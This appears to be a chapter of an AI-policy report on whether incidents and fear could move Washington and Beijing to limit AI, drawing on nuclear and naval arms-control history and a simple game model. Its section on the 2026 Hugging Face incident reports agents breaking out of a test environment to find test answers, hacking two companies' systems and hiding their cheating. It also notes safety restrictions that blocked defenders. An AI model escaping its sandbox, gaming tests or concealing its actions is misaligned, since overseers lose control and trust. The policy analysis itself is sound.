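The most detailed scheme was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. Under it, a new UN authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could contribute to a bomb, because the consultants did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages.

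Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress trusted him, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

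Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. According to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko also insisted on control within the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet officials also had reason to dislike inspections because they could reveal targets to an attacker.

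In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But a Soviet scientific adviser had recently warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification, so the proposal may have been mainly for show. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

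Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. One easily overlooked reason is that most American officials were not very worried about an arms race. They expected to keep their monopoly for years and then stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

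### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

The Soviet test started a secret argument in Washington about a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission all said they hoped nobody would develop it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb to be sure it worked, and other countries could detect the test from a distance. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test this way.

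McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, described in The New York Review of Books in 1982 how this idea got lost. As far as the records show, nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop it, and nobody put it to Truman. The president settled the matter in a seven-minute meeting in January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers said yes, he said the United States had no choice.

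The idea returned in 1952, when American scientists were close to a first test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, suggested a mutual promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, though only as an illustration. Such a promise did not need inspections, but Washington had insisted on them for six years. One official, John Ferguson, doubted the proposal's value because an agreement without inspectors would undermine the American argument that verification had to come first.

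The panel, which Oppenheimer chaired, recommended postponing the test. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that Soviet scientists would use the pause to catch up and then break it. Senior officials dismissed the recommendation in October, and the United States tested its device on 1 November. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

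Bundy was not neutral, since he had been the panel's executive secretary, but even he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. But he was discussing a halt by the United States alone. A mutual pledge would have given the Soviet Union a reason to hold back, and the United States would have been able to tell if it had not.

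Offering the pledge would probably have put the United States at little risk. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that the country could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test before doing anything and still caught up in time. Bundy found the calculation persuasive, but thought a president who held back alone would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviet Union then seemed to achieve a breakthrough.

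### Sputnik

The hydrogen bomb decision was secret, but the whole world heard when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. One American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science and language teaching. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but it turned out that the United States had more missiles. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966.

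In January 1958, Eisenhower proposed that countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government tied the proposal to the closure of American bases abroad. A treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit followed in 1967, when neither side much wanted to put them there. Military fear only partly explains the race to the Moon. Hatz cites research by Barnhart on the role of prestige, which suggests that the United States and China could compete hard over AI even where it gave neither a military advantage.

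### Battleships, and what ended the race

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns, where they usually had four. It made every existing battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to compete on nearly equal terms. The British Admiralty knew this, but it also knew that other navies were planning similar ships.

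Alarm sped up the Anglo-German naval race. In 1909 the British government planned to order four of the new battleships, but reports that Germany was secretly accelerating its programme led to a public campaign for eight, which Parliament funded. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Germany then shifted spending towards its army, and the naval race slowed without a treaty.

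The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a different race, between Britain, the United States and Japan. Leicht argues that good reasons for stopping had existed for years, but that agreement became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to continue and the United States had little need for more ships. Britain's national debt was roughly ten times its pre-war level. The American Congress had authorised a huge fleet in 1916 and no longer wanted to pay for it. Leicht leaves out Japan, which was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

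At the opening session of the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American warships. The treaty limited the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped most new construction for ten years. France and Italy accepted lower limits. The treaty needed no inspectors, because nobody could easily hide a ship that took years to build. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew the lowest ratio it would accept.

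No new weapon or sudden incident prompted the conference. Memories of the First World War helped, since many people partly blamed the earlier naval race for the war, so the exhaustion was political as well as financial. Navies went on competing in cruisers, whose total tonnage the agreement did not limit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Washington and Beijing since ChatGPT

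The United States was already treating AI as a contest with China before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the month before. In October 2023 it tightened the restrictions to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the original limits. Both governments also took precautions at home. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required many public services to undergo security assessments and providers to uphold "core socialist values". Neither government limited how powerful its own companies' models could become.

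In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump called the release "a wake-up call" for American industry. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the Race*.

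American export policy was less consistent. In April 2025 the administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It relented in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended selling the weaker chips as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Supporters and opponents of chip sales both wanted to beat China but disagreed about how to do it.

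Beijing treated DeepSeek as a national success. Xi Jinping met leading technology entrepreneurs in February, including DeepSeek's founder, and in March officials announced a state-backed fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) for AI and other advanced technologies. In April Xi told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. In July China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but the money went to self-reliance.

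Governments have reacted in more mixed ways to the stronger models of 2026. Early in the year the Pentagon designated the American developer Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not lift its limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government was treating the models as a military asset. But in September Washington and Beijing agreed on their dialogue and incident channel, which they had not done after either ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Trump was still rejecting global regulation in November. Both governments evidently feel some fear now, but it has not yet changed how they compete.

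### Why fear is not enough

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two governments, A and B, could both fear a disaster and still race. Each chooses restraint or racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If either races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that subtracts 100 from each side's payoff. In each cell, A's expected payoff comes first.

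| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −10 − 100*p*, 10 − 100*p* |
| A races | 10 − 100*p*, −10 − 100*p* | −100*p*, −100*p* |

If A expects B to restrain itself, restraint gives A 3 and racing gives it 10 − 100*p*, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds 7 percent. If A expects B to race, racing gives A −100*p* and restraint gives it −10 − 100*p*. Racing is then better by 10 however large *p* is, because A faces the same risk of disaster either way.

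Below 7 percent, the only stable outcome is for both sides to race. Above it, mutual restraint is also stable, because neither side gains by racing if the other holds back. Mutual racing remains stable too, because neither side gains by stopping alone. Greater fear can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but it does not move the two sides from racing to restraint. For that, each side needs assurance that the other will also hold back.

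The game also gives the amount of assurance required. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is A's better choice when

*q* > 10 / (3 + 100*p*).

When *p* is 10 percent, A must be at least 77 percent confident in B, but when *p* is 20 percent, 43 percent is enough. So fear helps, because it allows a government to take a chance on a rival it only half trusts. But a shock that raises *p* may also lower *q* if each side sees the other speeding up.

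Early detection can substitute for some of this trust. If A could spot B's cheating soon enough to catch up, A's loss from being left behind might be only 2 instead of 10. At a *p* of 10 percent, the confidence A needs would then fall from 77 to 40 percent. York's calculation about the hydrogen bomb implied much the same. A treaty with perfect verification would prevent either side from racing alone. Both sides would then choose between 3 for mutual restraint and −100*p* for a race, and would prefer restraint even if they saw no danger.

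The game leaves out the option of attacking. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that in the late 1940s several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening or using force against the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, describe a milder version for AI, in which the threat of sabotage deters each power from trying to dominate with superintelligence. A government convinced that *p* is high might find sabotage more attractive than a treaty.

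### Danger or prize

Leaders in the game act on what they believe *p* to be, and a capability demonstration often changes their estimate of the prize more than their estimate of the danger. If officials concluded from DeepSeek that winning alone was worth 20 instead of 10, restraint would be the best reply to restraint only if *p* exceeded 17 percent. An advance in AI could therefore raise both estimates without bringing governments closer to stopping. Experts also disagree about *p* for AI, so an official who wants to race can usually find one with a low estimate.

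Rough parity between rivals probably makes a treaty easier to write, but it probably also makes the period before the treaty more dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe think that rough equality in both nuclear and conventional power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier in 1946. If Washington is ahead and expects to win a race, mutual racing might be worth 6 to it and −6 to Beijing. Even a perfectly verified treaty would then appeal to Washington only if *p* were above 3 percent. Beijing might see a freeze as another Baruch Plan, since it would preserve the American lead. However, a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

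The cost of racing can make restraint a country's best choice even when its rival races, which fear of a shared disaster cannot do. If each side that races must also pay a cost *c*, and the danger *p* is set to zero, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once *c* exceeds 7. Once *c* exceeds 10, it is the best reply to racing too, because a country that stops racing also stops paying. Governments can also measure their own spending more easily than they can agree on the probability of a disaster. This is roughly why the German navy could fall behind after 1912 without a treaty, and why Hughes could offer to scrap ships that Congress did not want to finance.

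Leicht lists an AI race that becomes costly to its leaders as one possible trigger for an agreement. So far governments have little reason to feel exhausted, because private companies pay for most of the data centres and expect to earn the money back, whereas battleships never made a profit. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A collapse in AI investment might make governments feel the costs, though they could respond with subsidies.

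Finally, leaders are more likely to see a danger if it threatens whoever builds the technology. In the game, a disaster hits both sides, so a country that stops alone gives up the prize and remains exposed. If the disaster hit only the country that caused it, each country would do best to hold back once *p* exceeded 10 percent, even if its rival kept racing. If it hit only the rival, the danger would give a country no reason to stop racing, however high *p* was. An AI system that escaped control and damaged its developer's own country would therefore be a better argument for restraint than one that worked as intended in a cyberattack on another country.

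## Which AI incidents could move governments to bind themselves

Strictly, an event is a "warning shot" only if it makes decision-makers believe in a larger danger, though writers on AI policy use the term for almost any alarming news. Whether an event qualifies depends on its audience as well as on what happened. If an incident convinces a senator but not the president of the larger danger, it is a warning shot only for the senator.

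Most harm from AI is ordinary. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, officials learn about driverless cars but little about larger dangers from AI. A capability demonstration such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek's R1 is a warning shot only if officials see it mainly as a danger, and so far they have more often seen an advantage to gain. Some disasters would convince everyone but come too late for a treaty to help, such as an AI system spreading until no one could shut it down.

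Even a genuine warning shot can fail to produce an agreement, because governments also have to see it as a danger they share. Some kinds of incident are much easier to see that way than others.

### Five kinds of incident

The ratings below are judgments about events that, for the most part, have not happened.

| Incident | Visibility | Attribution to AI | Cross-border harm | US–China symmetry | Likely domestic reaction |
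|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with AI help | Very high | Poor | Very likely | High | Controls on models and on orders of DNA, but also more AI for medicine |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | High if services stop | Fair | Common | Low | Better defences, perhaps retaliation |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Low so far | Good if the developer cooperates | Possible | Potentially high | Blame for the developer, domestic safety rules |
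| Military accident | High | Disputed | Likely | High if both deploy such weapons | Nationalist anger, then perhaps narrow rules |
| Financial collapse | High | Slow and partial | Likely | Moderate | New rules for banks and markets |

Investigators would struggle to trace a biological attack to its source and to establish whether AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen's genome would probably not reveal whether its maker had asked a chatbot for help. The best evidence would be the chatbot's logs, which the company might not have kept. An attacker who ran an open-weight model privately might leave no logs.

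If investigators did find proof, a biological attack would give the United States and China unusually strong reasons to reach an agreement. A pandemic threatens both populations, and both governments want to keep biological weapons from terrorists. Like the NPT, a deal could mainly restrict parties other than the governments behind it, for example by barring the release of open-weight models with dangerous biological capabilities. This would be a bigger sacrifice for China than for the United States, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models.

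Military accidents have only sometimes led to binding agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one on incidents at sea in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres and several collisions. But when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, China held the American crew for eleven days and each government blamed the other. The two countries agreed on rules for such encounters only in 2014, and those rules are not binding. If an autonomous drone caused the next collision, each side would have to decide whether to believe that a machine had malfunctioned, and neither would want to show the other its software.

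Financial losses are easy to see, but their causes are hard to establish. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which some researchers dispute. After a crash that involved AI, regulators would probably write rules on how banks and traders use it. They would have little reason to restrict model training.

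Loss of control is the type of incident closest to the danger that a limit on frontier AI would address. American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, so each government could reasonably think that an accident in the other country might happen in its own the following year. There has now been one well-documented case of loss of control.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models left their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's network and the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. They were looking for answers to the test, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

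Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation organisation METR, testified to the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, or copies of its models working on tasks, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also said that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and injured nobody. They did not improve their scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

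Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own model on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), it had no legal duty to do so. California and New York require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could identify the likely source from radioactivity in the air over Stockholm, whereas the public learned the source of this attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

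Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the incident as a reason for the bill. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September and held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, the day after an advocacy group sued the company over the break-in. These steps clearly follow from the incident, though it was not always the only cause. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also connects the senators' September inquiries with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had accused AI companies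 of acting irresponsibly.

Other proposals were probably already under way and benefited from the timing. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a second House bill, introduced the same day as Lieu's, that would require independent security audits. An audit system would be hard to design in two days. Senator Mark Warner said the incident was "precisely why" the government should test models before release, but he had proposed such tests before OpenAI's disclosure. Kingdon's framework predicts that policy entrepreneurs will use a crisis to promote proposals they already have.

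The White House did less. Trump's technology adviser received a briefing and monitored the situation. Yet according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had recently used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because they were so good at hacking. If that account is right, the executive branch responded more strongly to a demonstrated capability than to an actual break-in.

In Europe, the Commission gained the power to demand documents and evaluations from frontier developers on 2 August. The AI Act had set that date two years earlier, so the incident cannot have caused the change, though The Next Web remarked on the timing. The act did produce some information about a related case. Under its rules on serious incidents, OpenAI told the Commission about a dormant website that its agents had taken over in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident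 report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The effect on relations between Washington and Beijing is the hardest to establish. The two governments agreed on their incident channel in September, but *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) shows that they were already discussing AI in May, when the main worry was Anthropic's Mythos model. Before the September summit, the American side wanted to talk about AI-directed cyberattacks, and a Reuters report by Laurie Chen mentions the Hugging Face break-in only as background. Xi Jinping's appeal for international cooperation on AI (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026) came on 17 July, four days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

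The incident may have made the channel easier to propose, but the governments could well have agreed on one anyway. An open letter from AI company employees and a call by several chief executives for a slowdown came in the same months, making the incident's effect even harder to isolate. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

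One reason the incident did not lead to more is that it looked like an American affair, with an American model attacking an American company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese model then helped with the defence. Hugging Face had turned to it because the safety restrictions on American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests to analyse the attack. By 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) was reporting fears that such restrictions would drive customers to Chinese companies. Some people were already treating a loss of control as a problem of market share.

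The same worry came up at Hawley's hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. If he is right, Beijing might have its own reasons for restraint. A little evidence also suggests that Chinese officials saw the incident as more than an American embarrassment. According to ChinaTalk, the science ministry's newspaper ran a report on 29 August that repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning to the world. A newspaper report is still far from a change in policy.

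### Cyberattacks by people using AI

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but people used AI as a tool in a wave of other cyberattacks that summer. On 19 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about hackers using AI, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported that groups from Iran and China were using it to attack many more targets, including critical infrastructure. A month earlier, a cyberattack had disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though it is still unclear whether AI was involved.

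The remedies under discussion were mainly defensive. Liu reported that Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told Hawley's hearing that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily producing new ways to attack them. He described an AI-guided attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette asked Congress for better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for companies under attack, but did not ask for limits on AI.

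According to Chen, American officials had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies share information to prevent AI-linked attacks. But sharing information would not restrain either country's developers.

Each government benefits from better cyber defence whatever the other does. A utility with better passwords is safer even if China never signs a treaty. AI also helps defenders, so more attacks give governments a reason to buy more of it. Attackers can use open-weight models, which a treaty could not withdraw from circulation. As WannaCry showed, the strongest states also want to keep their own cyberweapons. A sufficiently destructive attack, perhaps one that cut off power to a large city for weeks, might change these calculations. A steady rise in ordinary attacks probably will not, partly because no single event would force leaders to respond.

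### The sceptical case

Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that warning shots will help. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the evidence will stay ambiguous until it is too late.

The Hugging Face incident was ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who investigated it concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the test environment had never been truly sealed off. A reader could conclude that OpenAI needed better security, or that AI systems were beginning to escape human control. Both may be true, but only the second would justify an international agreement.

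Independent investigations can reduce ambiguity, however. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published one about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Governments also sometimes act before scientists have settled the cause, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

A related worry is that people will blame one company or country. Hawley summarised the law he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it". That is a reasonable principle of liability, but it treats the problem as one firm's carelessness, which is harder to believe when other firms have the same trouble. Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed him. By 6 August, Lieu was citing further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

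But these were American companies. A similar escape from a Chinese laboratory would do more to bring about an agreement than another American one, because each government would then have an accident of its own to worry about. Beijing would, however, have strong reasons to keep such an escape secret.

People also get used to repeated incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written in August 2025, predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The Hugging Face incident did make front-page news and led to a Senate hearing, but the prediction may hold for the next break-in of the same size. But repeated incidents can also produce drafts that later agreements build on, as Three Mile Island did for the Chernobyl conventions.

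The most serious objection is about severity. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them a second chance. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, so it might seem to call for a different remedy. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

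The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the claim about clumsiness. The agents were capable enough to break into two companies, but they also crashed one of OpenAI's internal services and got in each other's way. So, for at least a period, AI systems can do alarming things while people can still stop them. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and OpenAI failed to use an early chance to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff found suspicious activity by the agents after a security alert on 27 June but decided not to stop the test.

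### How much would a disaster change sceptics' minds?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, is often cited as evidence that even terrible events would not persuade doubters. Its 22 participants held very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse almost as bad. The typical estimate was 20 percent among the worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 0.12 percent among the sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records.

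The participants also estimated how far various events before 2030 would change their minds. One was a series of escalating AI disasters that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The sceptics expected this to raise their estimate only from about 0.1 to 0.25 percent. They expected to raise it to about 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

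These are very small changes, but they do not show that a disaster would fail to change policy. By Bayes' theorem, if *D* is the series of disasters and *C* is an existential catastrophe,

P(*C* given *D*) / P(*C*) = P(*D* given *C*) / P(*D*) = 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5.

The sceptics' answers therefore imply that such disasters are only two and a half times as likely in a future that ends in catastrophe as overall. That view makes sense for someone who expects smaller disasters in many futures that humanity survives, or who thinks a disaster would frighten governments into making AI safer. In the second case, the small change would reflect confidence in warning shots.

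The financial threshold was also fairly low. WannaCry's estimated cost came close to it, so the imagined disaster could have been only slightly more expensive than an attack most people have forgotten. People can also support limits on AI without believing that it will probably end humanity, just as the governments that adopted the Chernobyl conventions feared more fallout rather than extinction.

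The study better supports a narrower claim, that one disaster would probably not be enough to produce an agreement that required politicians to share the worried experts' view of extinction risk. An agreement that politicians could justify by the disaster itself would be much easier to get, but it might not cover the more capable systems that worry the experts most.

### Hoping for a disaster

Anyone who believes that only a disaster will bring a treaty may start to hope for a disaster. The moral objection is that the victims would not have agreed to suffer for everyone else's benefit.

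A consequentialist could reply that a disaster might save more lives than it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster kills 10,000 people but raises the chance of an effective treaty by one percentage point, and that the treaty would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the disaster would save 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation.

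The one-percentage-point change in the chance of a treaty could just as easily be a decrease. Sputnik led to a larger arms race, and a frightening AI incident could make governments more secretive or persuade them to build faster. If the disaster is as likely to lower the chance of a treaty by one point as to raise it, the expected benefit is zero, and 10,000 people still die. Nobody has good enough evidence about the direction of the effect to wish for those deaths, let alone to cause them or neglect to prevent them. Advocates who seemed to welcome a disaster would also deserve to lose the public's trust when they most needed it.

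The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book advises people to prepare for warning shots but not to pray for a minor catastrophe. It is reasonable, though, to hope for convincing evidence that hurts nobody. The sceptics in the forecasting study expected an alarming test result to raise their estimate six times as much, in percentage points, as a series of disasters would.

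## How elite and public opinion shape the chance of an agreement

Opinion about AI changed a lot in 2026 without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. How much this helps the chance of an agreement depends on whose opinion changed. The American public votes, and experts and company leaders know the technology and can get the attention of journalists and politicians. But very few people can commit the United States or China to an agreement. In Washington they are the president, a few advisers and, for a treaty, 67 senators, and in Beijing they are Xi Jinping and the small group around him. The researcher Oliver Guest uses the term "risk awareness moment" for a time when concern among such people, or the public, is so high that measures requiring sacrifices become possible.

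One week in September 2026 showed how far a warning can spread. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) described the episode. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that members of Congress were soon begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies agreed with him within nine hours.

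President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The order of events may make the links between them look stronger than they were, since Amodei gave other reasons for his call for a slowdown and did not credit Coxon.

A warning about AI can fail to change policy. The public may distrust whoever gives it, or believe it but vote on other issues. Officials may also believe it but still conclude that their country has to race to develop AI.

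### What people inside the field have asked for

Between 2023 and 2026, prominent people in AI went from naming a danger to proposing ways to slow down.

| Date | Statement | Backers | International request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Make the risk a global priority, with no specific measure |
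| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | More than 800 at launch, later over 100,000 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies by mid-September | An international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Amodei, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Coordination among democracies, then with authoritarian governments |
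| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Amodei | American coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 statement, a single sentence ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised the 2025 statement, which made the clearest demand for an international prohibition. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, but not the chief executives of the leading AI companies, who would have to stop building under a prohibition.

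The July 2026 letter brought company insiders back with a smaller request. Signers wanted the US government to "support an international effort" on technical and governance tools (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

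OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This was a noticeable change. In early June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, while OpenAI stressed that democratic governments had to set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Then, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused its model training.

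Amodei also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gives two reasons for now wanting one. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face agents had been badly misaligned. They were not very capable, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

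His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors raises legal problems.
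3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

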